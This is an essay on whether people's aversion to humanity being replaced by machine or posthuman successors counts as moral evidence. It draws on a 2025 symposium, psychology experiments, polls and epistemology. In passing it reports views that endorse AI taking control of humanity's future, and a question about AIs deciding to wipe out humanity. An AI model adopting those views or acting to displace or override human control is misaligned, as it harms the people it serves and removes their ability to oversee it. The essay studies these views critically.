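# Do moral intuitions against posthuman or machine successors count as evidence?

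## Machine successors and the aversion to them

Successionism is the view that humanity's replacement by suitable successors would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. In this debate, a successor is a machine or posthuman that replaces humanity as the main holder of power, the main bearer of valuable experience, or both. A posthuman is a being descended from humans through enhancement, uploading (copying a mind onto a computer) or merger with machines, and too changed to count as human in the ordinary sense. Many people recoil from the idea of humanity being replaced. Philosophers and technologists disagree about whether this aversion is evidence of how good or bad such a future would be, or only reflects something about the people who feel it.

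Both sides met in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium on what he calls a "Worthy Successor". Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), written by a reporter who attended, the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, possibly not the best one, and the audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that he could accept the end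 of humanity because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The reporter thought the average person would probably find such answers repugnant.

It is unclear how common the view is. Vox calls it "not a fringe view", and in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian and one of the view's fiercest critics, places it close to the mainstream of Silicon Valley. A symposium whose organiser chose the guests is weak evidence of that, and Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that the view is uncommon in the rest of the country.

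The idea is much older than today's AI systems. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to machine heirs in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 magazine article that robots would inherit the earth as our children. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells the story, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should arrange its own extinction once artificial beings could lead better lives on the same resources. Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, likened AIs to children in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, and asked whether any parent would want a button that turns a child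 off. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Writers on the subject credit the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name "successionism".

Some statements do not clearly endorse or reject replacement. In October 2026 Musk, who had taken the human side against Page, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) records that many readers took him to be endorsing replacement, but Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

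### Kinds of succession

Such remarks are difficult partly because "succession" covers more than one change. Succession in control means that other beings, not humans, make the decisions that shape the future, and perhaps those that shape individual lives. Succession in experience means that human lives no longer make up most of what is valuable in the world. Either can happen without the other. A benevolent AI might govern ten billion contented people, who would still have nearly all the experiences worth having. Or a human government might rule over trillions of happy digital minds, whose lives would then hold most of the world's value, and it would have to justify giving them no say. Faggella wants both changes. He defines a Worthy Successor, as quoted by Torres, as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that one would gladly see it, and not humanity, control the government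 and determine the future path of life.

Succession in control alone has recently been named "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports that Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in the AI industry, distinguishes it from successionism. Successionists think AI should rule even if it tramples on human interests, while handoverists put human interests first and conclude that well-aligned AIs in control would serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, also doubts that many people welcome extinction, but she constantly met handoverism after moving to San Francisco, often among people who were more resigned to it than keen on it. She estimates that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the laboratories hold this view, though she was new to the area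 and did not base the figure on a survey. Reports of how common successionism is may therefore conflict partly because they count different views.

Successors may also differ in their origins. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes posthumans who are transformed humans from machines built from scratch, which would displace humanity much as an invasive species displaces an island's natives. Many who want the posthuman route object strongly to the machine one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears to be one of them. He has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that proposes to preserve his brain for later uploading. A biologist at the New York symposium also favoured merger, and said that only a select group of people would make it through.

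Torres counts both routes as the end of the species. Someone could favour creating posthumans and still want ordinary humans to live on beside them, but Torres thinks this "coexistence view" is implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep creatures who were useless and consumed resources. This prediction assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them. Human behaviour is mixed, since people clear forests but also maintain nature reserves.

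Philosophers also dispute whether the posthuman route would preserve anybody. Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, holds that an upload would not be the same person as the original, so uploading would be an expensive form of suicide. If he is right, a person who uploads dies and leaves behind a machine with her memories. Someone who accepts that outcome but finds machine successors repellent would need a reason other than survival for treating the two differently, such as the copy's resemblance to the original. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson challenges the distinction in another way, by counting AIs that inherit human culture as literal descendants.

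### What people may be recoiling from

A person who recoils at "AI will replace us" may be reacting to any of five things, and most descriptions of the prospect mix them together.

The most obvious of these is killing. Sutton was asked about AIs that decide to wipe out humanity. That would be the murder of about eight billion people, which almost any moral outlook can condemn without a theory of successors. Horror would be just as appropriate if the killers were human and had no successors.

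Humanity could also end without any killing, if people had fewer and fewer children. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says he meets people in AI who think it is unethical to have human babies, because a baby would tie its parents to the biological world. Torres calls the dying out of our species "terminal extinction", and uses "final extinction" for when it also leaves no successors. The successionists whom Torres criticises regard only final extinction as a catastrophe. People who dislike the thought of terminal extinction may have in mind the last generations growing old in an emptying world, or the end of a lineage and of everything it had left unfinished.

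Loss of control is a separate concern from extinction, because people could lose control and still survive. In the handover Teslo describes, people live on in comfort while an AI decides where their civilisation is going, and she finds this closer to a dystopia than a utopia. She objects both to being ruled and to not having agreed to it. One could make the same objection to a benevolent human dynasty that no one could remove.

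Others fear successors that feel nothing. In *Should The Future Be Human?* Alexander says he would accept AI successors more readily if they had certain features, including consciousness and division into many distinct individuals. He observes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling these. On most views of value, a galaxy of machines without experience would contain nobody for whom anything went well. Many advocates of machine successors share this judgment about value. The flame Faggella wants successors to carry is a flame of consciousness, so on his view a successor without it would not be worth having. These advocates and the critics still disagree about whether the machines would be conscious, which is a question of fact.

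All of these are absent if everyone alive agrees to the change, nobody dies sooner than they otherwise would, the last humans live well and stay in control of their own affairs to the end, and the successors are conscious and lead happier lives than humans ever did. Someone who still thinks this future is worse than a human one disagrees with the successionist about value itself, and no safeguard or discovery about machine consciousness would remove the disagreement. Voluntary replacement by happier conscious successors is therefore the only one of the five cases that isolates the philosophical question.

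The voluntary case is also the furthest from anything likely to happen, which can mislead both sides. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whatever succession is coming if nobody prevents it. Opponents can make the reverse mistake. When asked about the voluntary case, they may still react to the murderous one, because the stipulations are hard to believe and the films they have seen mostly show murderous machines.

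### Intuition, and three roles for the aversion

A careful person might keep the stipulations in view and still recoil. Philosophers who appeal to reactions of this sort usually call them intuitions. An intuition is the state in which a claim seems true to someone before anyone has given an argument for it. For example, when most people hear of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five, the killing seems wrong to them at once, and they look for the reasons later.

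An intuition differs from a belief, since it can persist in someone who knows it is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Many people who have followed the proof report that switching still seems to make no difference.

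An intuition also differs from a feeling, though the two often occur together. A viewer may shudder at a film of open-heart surgery even though the operation doesn't seem at all wrong to them. The aversion to successors can include disgust, dread and grief, and in some people it also includes the intuition that a world of happy successors would be worse than a world of humans. That claim can be true or false. Disgust alone involves no such claim, unless emotions are themselves a way of perceiving value, as some philosophers hold.

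The aversion could play three different roles in an argument. First, it could be evidence of a moral fact. In that case, a future with machine successors is better or worse regardless of how anyone reacts to it, and the aversion matters to the extent that it is a reliable sign of which it is.

The aversion could instead help make the outcome bad. If people suffer from watching their kind being displaced, their suffering counts against the change. On many views, so does the defeat of what they wanted for the world after their deaths. A more ambitious version relies on attitude-dependence, the view that what is valuable depends on what valuers care about, or would care about after reflection. Vox's reporter leans this way when she writes that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". An advocate of succession can reply that the successors would also be valuers, and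 would presumably be valuable to themselves.

The aversion could instead be a preference that others must respect, whether or not it is evidence of anything. A homeowner who refuses to sell does not have to prove that the building planned for the site would be worse than her house. Kulveit's appeal to legitimacy works the same way, arguing that most humans want their children to inherit the future and that the main ways of overriding them are force and trickery. Teslo likewise asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into plans for a handover. Neither argument depends on a future of successors being worse in itself.

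Suppose a drug in the water supply removed everyone's aversion overnight. If the aversion was evidence, the future would be as good or bad as before, and humanity would only have lost a source of information about it. If the aversion made the outcome bad by causing distress, some of the badness would be gone. On the version of attitude-dependence based on reflection, whether the outcome was still bad would depend on whether people thinking clearly would want their old concern back. If the aversion was a preference with a claim on others, nobody would be left to press the claim, though whoever drugged the water would have wronged everyone who drank it.

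Advocates of succession mostly dispute that the aversion is evidence. They argue that it has discreditable causes, such as an evolved wariness of rivals, which would have produced it whether or not succession was bad. They also argue that it is resistance to change, and that people would feel much the same about any sufficiently large departure from the world they know. Finally, they argue, as Page did to Musk, that it is a prejudice in favour of one's own species. *A Case Against Successionism for Galaxy Brain Gavin* attributes this last charge to an imagined thinker who values flourishing intelligence in any form and regards the ordinary wish for friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies as mere bias.

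## What surveys and experiments show about the aversion

Advocates of succession have several explanations for the aversion, but it is less clear exactly what people are averse to. Psychologists and pollsters have measured reactions to human extinction, humanlike robots, mind uploading and sentient AI, each of which resembles something a person might dislike about succession. None of the studies asked about voluntary replacement by happier conscious successors.

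### Extinction with and without killing

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said it would. On average, participants also felt a moral obligation to prevent it. These answers leave open what makes extinction bad, which matters here because successors could make up for some of the losses but not others. They might have a long and happy future in humanity's place, but they could not compensate people who had died in a catastrophe.

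Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out which loss people had in mind. Across several studies, 2,507 members of the public and students compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. People who think mainly of the victims should pick the first difference, which involves four times as many deaths, while people who think mainly of humanity's future should pick the second, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.

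Other participants answered the same questions about altered scenarios. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the greater one.

| Scenario | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| A catastrophe kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
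| A catastrophe kills people, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the basic scenario, most people seem to have been thinking of the victims, though they still cared about extinction, which they had already ranked as the worst outcome. Oxford students answered similarly, with 37 percent choosing the last step in the basic scenario and 77 percent in the utopian one. But among 71 people whose most important cause was preventing such disasters, 86 percent chose the last step even without hearing about a utopia.

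The sterility scenario is the closest of these to a peaceful end of humanity, because nobody dies early. More than four in five participants in both countries still ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, so people do not dislike the end of the species only because they picture a massacre. It is less certain that removing the deaths makes people think more about the future. The share choosing the last step doubled in Britain, but the American increase of ten percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The catastrophe also sterilised people without their consent, including some who may have wanted children, and participants could object to that without caring what became of the species.

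The utopia result suggests that people think extinction is worse when the future it prevents is better. A successionist might welcome this, since successors with excellent lives could supply such a future. But all the happy beings in the scenario were human. Participants also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", a statement that was not in the reminder about the long term. Some of the increase from 50 to 77 percent in Britain may therefore reflect concern about losing culture rather than happiness. A successionist would need to know which loss the participants minded, because machines that had learned from human writing might preserve much of that culture, while happy machines with no connection to humanity would preserve none of it.

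Schubert and colleagues attribute the zebra result to weaker feelings for the individual victims. Participants may also have cared about the survival of a species, apart from what happens to its members. People could care about humanity in the same way, and if they do, no amount of happiness among its successors would satisfy them.

Careful thinkers were, if anything, more troubled by extinction. In both Britain and America, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were somewhat more likely to choose the last step. Other people's arguments may have less effect. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, reports that arguments did little to change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this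 century at 5 percent, and people thought it would have to be about 30 percent to deserve the highest priority. People can think an event terrible and still rank it below more likely ones.

### Robots that pass for human

People may also dislike the successors themselves. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) report six experiments on how people would react to robots indistinguishable from humans. They showed participants a photograph of a real person and told some of them that it was a robot.

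In the first experiment, with 204 people, participants' comfort with the idea of meeting the person in a photograph averaged 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Just believing that the same face belonged to a robot lowered the average to 5.7, and it was 4.3 when participants saw one of today's visibly artificial robots. In the second experiment, 301 people imagined shopping at a pharmacy. They rated the human assistant 8.6 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and a robot that looked identical 1.7. A real robot called Erica scored 0.9, so looking exactly like a human added less than one point.

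When the researchers interviewed people about such robots, many said that being a living organism has value in itself. To follow this up, the third experiment had 201 people rate a shop assistant in a health store. They gave the supposed robot 1.0 out of 10 for being a living, biological being, and the human 7.6. For consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, the scores were 1.7 and 7.0. Participants also expected worse service from the robot. Once the researchers accounted for the ratings of biology and mind, the robot label no longer predicted a lower opinion of the service. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots a mind because robots are not biological.

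The experiment does not establish this, though it is plausible. Everyone who learned that the assistant was a robot also learned that she was not biological, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two facts. They would have needed further cases, such as a robot grown from living tissue or a human whose neurons had gradually been replaced with silicon.

The word "speciesism" in the title is also apt only if participants had no good reason to deny the robots a mind. The description in the third experiment called the robots "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", but then explained this in terms of looks, movement, conversation and work. A participant could believe all of that and still doubt that the robot felt anything. Such doubts about the near future are common even among people who know the technology. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler,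 Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The median researcher put the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 at 25 percent, and the median member of the public put it at 30 percent. Both groups thought it more likely in the long run. The median estimate of the chance that it would never happen was 10 percent among researchers and 25 percent among the public.

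The fourth experiment is more relevant to the dispute about succession, because the researchers tried to change people's minds about machine consciousness. Two hundred participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then looked at a picture of Erica. Their answers, on scales from 0 to 10, differed as follows.

| | Robots could be conscious | Robots could not be conscious |
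|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Threat to safety | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Threat to the line between humans and machines | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Some of the discomfort with robots therefore seems to depend on the belief that they are not conscious, and it should shrink if people came to think they were. But people who had heard the case for conscious robots also saw a greater threat to what sets humans apart. Proof that the successors were conscious might therefore ease one worry and increase another. The experiment had no control group that watched neither video, so it cannot show whether one professor reduced people's discomfort or the other increased it.

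Brief familiarity did not prevent lower ratings. In the fifth experiment, with 610 people, some participants rated a shop assistant they believed was human, then learned that she was a robot. They lowered their ratings to about the level given by people who had known from the start. Two days earlier, everyone had answered a questionnaire with items such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Among participants who knew from the start, only those with higher scores on the questionnaire, about 65 percent of the sample, rated the robot significantly below the human.

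In the sixth experiment, 519 people read about robots that were indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", yet on average they rated the robots' ability to understand that they were being harmed at only 47 out of 100. That rating fell to 40 when the robots' job was to work in radioactive mines until they died, and moral concern for the robots fell from 51 to 35. De Freitas and colleagues think people play down a robot's mind when they want to use the robot for something unpleasant.

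All these ratings concern robots as staff, companions or miners, and a person could dislike a robot pharmacist without thinking that a world of such robots would be bad. The ratings do show that participants do not simply accept a statement that a machine has a mind like theirs. This makes judgements about such a world hard to study, because answers about "conscious successors" may be about successors that participants believe are not conscious.

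### One person's upload

Mind uploading lacks several of the features that make succession frightening. The posthuman used to be a human, chose the change and replaced nobody else. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. In the story the studies used, which was modelled on one by Hans Moravec, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each onto a computer. His body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then said how far they approved or disapproved of what he had done.

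In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people recruited online a story about a human mind continuing in a machine and measured their approval on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Average approval was close to neutral, at 4.6 among people who believed in no afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among believers. People who felt more strongly that their own lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved a little less. The sample was about a third atheist and may have been more favourable than the general public, but even the believers were near the midpoint. The idea of a single human mind continuing in a machine therefore seems to provoke much less aversion than most people feel towards succession.

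In one of the 2018 studies, approval also did not differ significantly whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, though with only 160 people the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Another study found no difference in approval between a version in which his heart kept beating and one in which it stopped.

The best-known result of this research is a link between disgust and disapproval. People who reported more sexual disgust, for instance at overhearing strangers having sex, approved less of the upload. In the two studies that measured it, each extra point on the seven-point disgust scale went with 0.17 to 0.20 points less approval, a gap of about one point between the least and the most easily disgusted. Concern for moral purity predicted disapproval in all four studies. Disgust at sources of infection, such as dog mess, did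 not predict disapproval. Participants did not find the scientist's action very disgusting, rating it 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7 on average, so most of them were not reacting with strong disgust when they judged it.

Nobody has a good explanation for the link between sexual disgust and aversion to mind uploading. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a University of Helsinki press release, Laakasuo suggested that uploads could multiply by dividing, as amoebas do, which would make sex obsolete. He later said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that his group had found the link repeatedly but still could not explain it. Approval of uploading is also linked to personality, as people who score higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, tend to view it more favorably.

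Interest in science fiction predicted approval in all four of the 2018 studies. In the three Finnish ones, each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest went with 0.2 to 0.3 points more approval. Reading science fiction may get people used to such ideas, or people who already like the ideas may read more of it. Laakasuo and colleagues measured interest without varying it, so their data fit both accounts. These traits leave most of the disagreement unexplained. In the study of 303 Finnish students, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for 9 percent of the variation in approval.

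The 2018 paper also argues that people see uploading as a way to extend life rather than a kind of death, which would put them at odds with philosophers who regard it as suicide. As evidence, it reports that people with more fear of death approved more of uploading, at least before the researchers controlled for disgust. It also reports that people who condemn suicide approve more of uploading, but this finding is doubtful. The paper describes a high score on its suicide scale as approval of suicide, which would reverse the result.

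### Fear of AI in the polls

Respondents in surveys of the general public are much less relaxed, but they were asked about technologies spreading through society, not about one man's choice. The most detailed of these surveys is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Sentience was defined as the capacity to have good and bad experiences. At the end of 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, 58 percent of 1,232 US adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Support was 62 percent among 1,169 respondents in the spring of 2023, and 70 percent among 1,099 in a supplementary survey that began soon afterwards. Opinion may have changed since people began to use more capable systems.

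Majorities in the supplementary survey also wanted to ban AI smarter than humans (63 percent), humans enhanced with AI (71 percent) and hybrids of robots and humans (72 percent). The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of the three, which suggests that people are not worried only about powerful machines. Mixing humans and machines seems to trouble them too, much as the idea of a conscious robot did in the fourth experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. But people may also fear that enhanced humans would use their power to dominate everyone else.

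Fear was widespread. In the supplementary survey, 48 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but at least a fifth of respondents must have supported a ban on sentient AI without agreeing that extinction was likely. They may have thought a world with sentient machines worse in itself, but they could also have been concerned about jobs, lesser dangers or the welfare of the machines. In the main 2023 survey, 71 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and at least 32 percent of the sample must have held that view while also wanting to ban them. Someone could consistently hold both views if they expected people to mistreat sentient AIs.

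The other questions in a survey may also affect people's answers. Three bans appeared in both 2023 surveys, and support for each was four to eight points higher in the supplementary survey, which had more questions about risks to humans. Anthis and colleagues mention these extra questions as a possible cause, along with the later date and chance. If the questions are the cause, these polls partly reflect how much people had just been thinking about danger.

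A 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for bans. When asked about AI with subjective experience, 31 percent of the public agreed with a government ban and 41 percent disagreed. But 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, only 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. The survey offered a neutral midpoint, which may have attracted people with no firm opinion, and "subjective experience" may sound less alarming than "sentience". A majority that depends on the wording of the question is weak evidence of what people value.

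In the same survey, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 percent disagreed. This is the clearest sign that fear is part of the aversion. Most advocates require a worthy successor to be conscious, but much of the public sees consciousness as a reason for alarm. As long as people expect conscious machines to be dangerous, their opposition to them is little evidence of how they would judge a future in which the machines were harmless and flourishing.

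### An experiment on voluntary replacement

Researchers could ask about that future directly with existing methods. Participants would read that humanity ends because everyone alive freely agrees to have no more children, and that the last humans live well. One group would then read that nobody comes after them. Another would read that conscious machines take over and lead happier lives than humans ever did, and a third would read that equally capable machines take over but feel nothing. Other groups would read about enhanced descendants of humans, or about an unrelated human population that moves in and becomes as happy as the conscious machines.

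The unrelated humans matter most for the comparison because, with them as successors, a people dies out in both stories and only the kind of being that follows changes. If humanity carried on instead, the stories would also differ in whether a people came to an end. The researchers could also raise the machines' happiness step by step to see whether any amount makes up for their not being human.

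Surveys should ask participants how good each future is as a whole, and ask separately how the story makes them feel, how dangerous it seems, and whether anyone would be entitled to prevent it. Surveys so far have mostly asked about policy or comfort, so researchers have to guess the value judgement behind the answers.

The greatest difficulty would be getting participants to believe the story. Participants who gave "mentally indistinguishable" robots 47 out of 100 for understanding harm will not all accept that the machines in a story are happy, and some will suspect that the humans did not consent freely. Researchers could ask them afterwards what they had believed, but simply discarding the doubters would be a mistake, because people who readily accept conscious machines probably like machines better to begin with. It would be safer to assign some participants at random to hear an argument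 for machine consciousness first, as in the robot experiment, and to add a group that hears no argument. With 200 people for each version, the number De Freitas and colleagues used in their larger experiments, the study could detect fairly small differences. It should also run in several countries, since the existing work comes mostly from the United States, Britain and Finland.

If people who had come to believe the story rated the happy machines as highly as the happy newcomers, the aversion would be mainly to killing, coercion and machines that feel nothing, and most successionists could share it. If they still rated the machines lower, many people would have an intuition that replacing humans with machines makes the world worse even when nobody is wronged and the machines flourish. Philosophers could then argue about whether to trust that intuition.

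## How an intuition could count against the case for replacement

Suppose researchers ran such an experiment and found that most people still rated the happy machines below the happy newcomers, even when they believed every detail of the story. A successionist could accept the result and ask why it matters, since people have often been wrong about what is valuable. Whether it matters depends on how intuitions support moral claims in general.

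### Why intuitions might count

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy is the one John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone who uses it starts with her own moral judgements and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever seems less credible on reflection, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology.

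The aversion could be one of the judgements she starts with. She might believe that a world is better the happier its inhabitants are, but also judge that it would be a serious loss if happier machines replaced humanity. She can't keep both views. She could decide that happiness is only part of what makes a world good, or conclude that she was wrong about the machines. The method doesn't determine in advance which view she should revise, so the aversion has some evidential weight but isn't decisive.

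Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgements. They need not come from experts, since Rawls recommended the procedure to all his readers, as T. R. Edward points out. But many of the survey answers would probably fail his test, because frightened people are badly placed to judge a peaceful replacement. It is harder to say whether respondents have too much at stake, because everyone who could answer the question is human. However, a replacement that took three centuries would do very little harm to people alive today, so they could judge it almost as calmly as they judge the affairs of strangers.

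Other philosophers would admit any opinion at the start, including one formed in fear, and rely on later reflection to remove the bad ones. Richard Brandt's objection, which applies to both versions, was that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial moral beliefs are likely to be true, and that if they are not, making them consistent may only produce a consistent fiction. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the beliefs' credibility comes largely from the process of reflection, because someone who has tested her view against all the relevant arguments is usually better placed than someone who has not. That reply gives little support to a reaction measured in a five-minute questionnaire. It would support an opponent of succession who had studied the best arguments for it and still thought it a loss, but it would equally support a successionist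 who had studied the best arguments against it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks intuitions have some weight even before this process begins. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is roughly that if something seems true to a person, that gives her at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Phenomenal Conservatism*). A defeater may be evidence that the claim is false or evidence that the appearance is unreliable. If a wall looks red to someone but the painter tells her he painted it white, she has the first kind. If she notices a red lamp shining on the wall, she has the second kind, and she should stop trusting how the wall looks, even though it may really be red.

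On Huemer's view, if replacement seems to someone a terrible loss, she may count that against it before she can explain what would be lost. Her justification may be slight, however. In *Ethical Intuitionism* he suggests that the more obvious something seems, the better justified it is, so firm intuitions take precedence over wavering ones. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the intuition that torturing a cat for fun is wrong, and few moral claims seem more obvious. Most people probably find it much less obvious that a world of happy conscious machines would be worse than a world of less happy humans, at least once they set aside killing and coercion.

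Critics think Huemer's principle is too generous. It seems to give people some justification for absurd beliefs, provided the beliefs strike them as true. It also seems to let appearances justify beliefs even when the appearances come from bad sources. If a man's fear of robots makes their lives seem worthless to him, many philosophers would deny that this appearance justifies him in believing they are worthless, even if he doesn't know that fear is the cause.

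Trusting appearances does not commit anyone to common-sense morality either, though Huemer notes in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008) that people often link the two. He has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, the view that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Most people recoil from that too, but Huemer finds the premises that support it more compelling than the recoil. A successionist could likewise say that the premises supporting replacement are more compelling than the intuition against it.

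Two other philosophers doubt that their colleagues use intuitions as evidence at all. Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that philosophers who call their evidence "intuitions" mistake facts about the world for facts about their own minds. Edmund Gettier, for example, challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by describing people who have such a belief but lack knowledge. On Williamson's view, the evidence against the definition is that these people lack knowledge, not that readers feel they do. Herman Cappelen examined a series of famous thought experiments in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) and concluded that their inventors generally argued for their verdicts rather than relying on how things seemed.

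If Williamson and Cappelen are right, an opponent of succession should give reasons why replacement would be a loss, instead of reporting how it strikes people. But the reports could still matter to someone who has heard both sides and can't decide. She can ask why so many people believe that replacement would be a loss, and whether they believe it partly because it is true. For her, their reactions are evidence in the same way that witnesses' statements are.

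### What a reaction is worth

How much the witnesses should change her view depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose she gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that replacement by happier successors would be a serious loss. Suppose also that people would be 90 percent likely to feel the aversion if the claim were true, and 60 percent likely if it were false. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 1 by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so her credence, or degree of belief, should rise from 50 to 60 percent.

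Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 200 equally likely possibilities, the claim is true in 100, and people feel the aversion in 90 of those. The claim is false in the other 100, and people feel the aversion in 60 of those. Once she learns that people feel it, 150 possibilities remain, and the claim is true in 90 of them, or 60 percent.

The table keeps the first probability at 90 percent and varies the second. All the figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

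| Chance of the aversion if replacement would be a serious loss | Chance of the aversion if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

The aversion is as common in the first row as in the last, but in the first row it provides no evidence. How widespread or strong a feeling is matters only if it would have been less widespread or strong had the claim been false. Debunking arguments trace the aversion to causes unconnected with the claim's truth. If such an argument succeeds, it raises the second number to the level of the first, and the aversion no longer counts as evidence.

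The surveys also show fear and doubt about machine minds. These would make people recoil from a voluntary replacement by happy conscious beings whether or not it would be a loss, which is a separate reason to put the second number high.

With the figures in the second row, a lack of aversion would have been stronger evidence than the aversion is. People would have had a 10 percent chance of feeling no aversion if the claim were true and a 40 percent chance if it were false, so its absence would have lowered the onlooker's credence from 50 to 20 percent. Aversion is weak evidence when nearly everyone would feel it whether or not the claim were true.

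The calculation makes sense for moral claims even if they are necessary truths. On many views, if replacement would be a loss, this is a necessary truth, like a truth of arithmetic. But one can be uncertain about a necessary truth, and the probabilities describe what an uncertain person should expect to observe. For example, a pupil's answer to a long multiplication is evidence about the product, even though the product could not have been different.

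A weak signal from each of millions of people would add up to strong evidence if their reactions were independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one person's reaction doesn't help predict anyone else's. Ten independent reactions with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a credence of 50 percent to 98 percent. But the reactions are very unlikely to be independent if people recoil because they share an evolved disposition or have all seen the same films.

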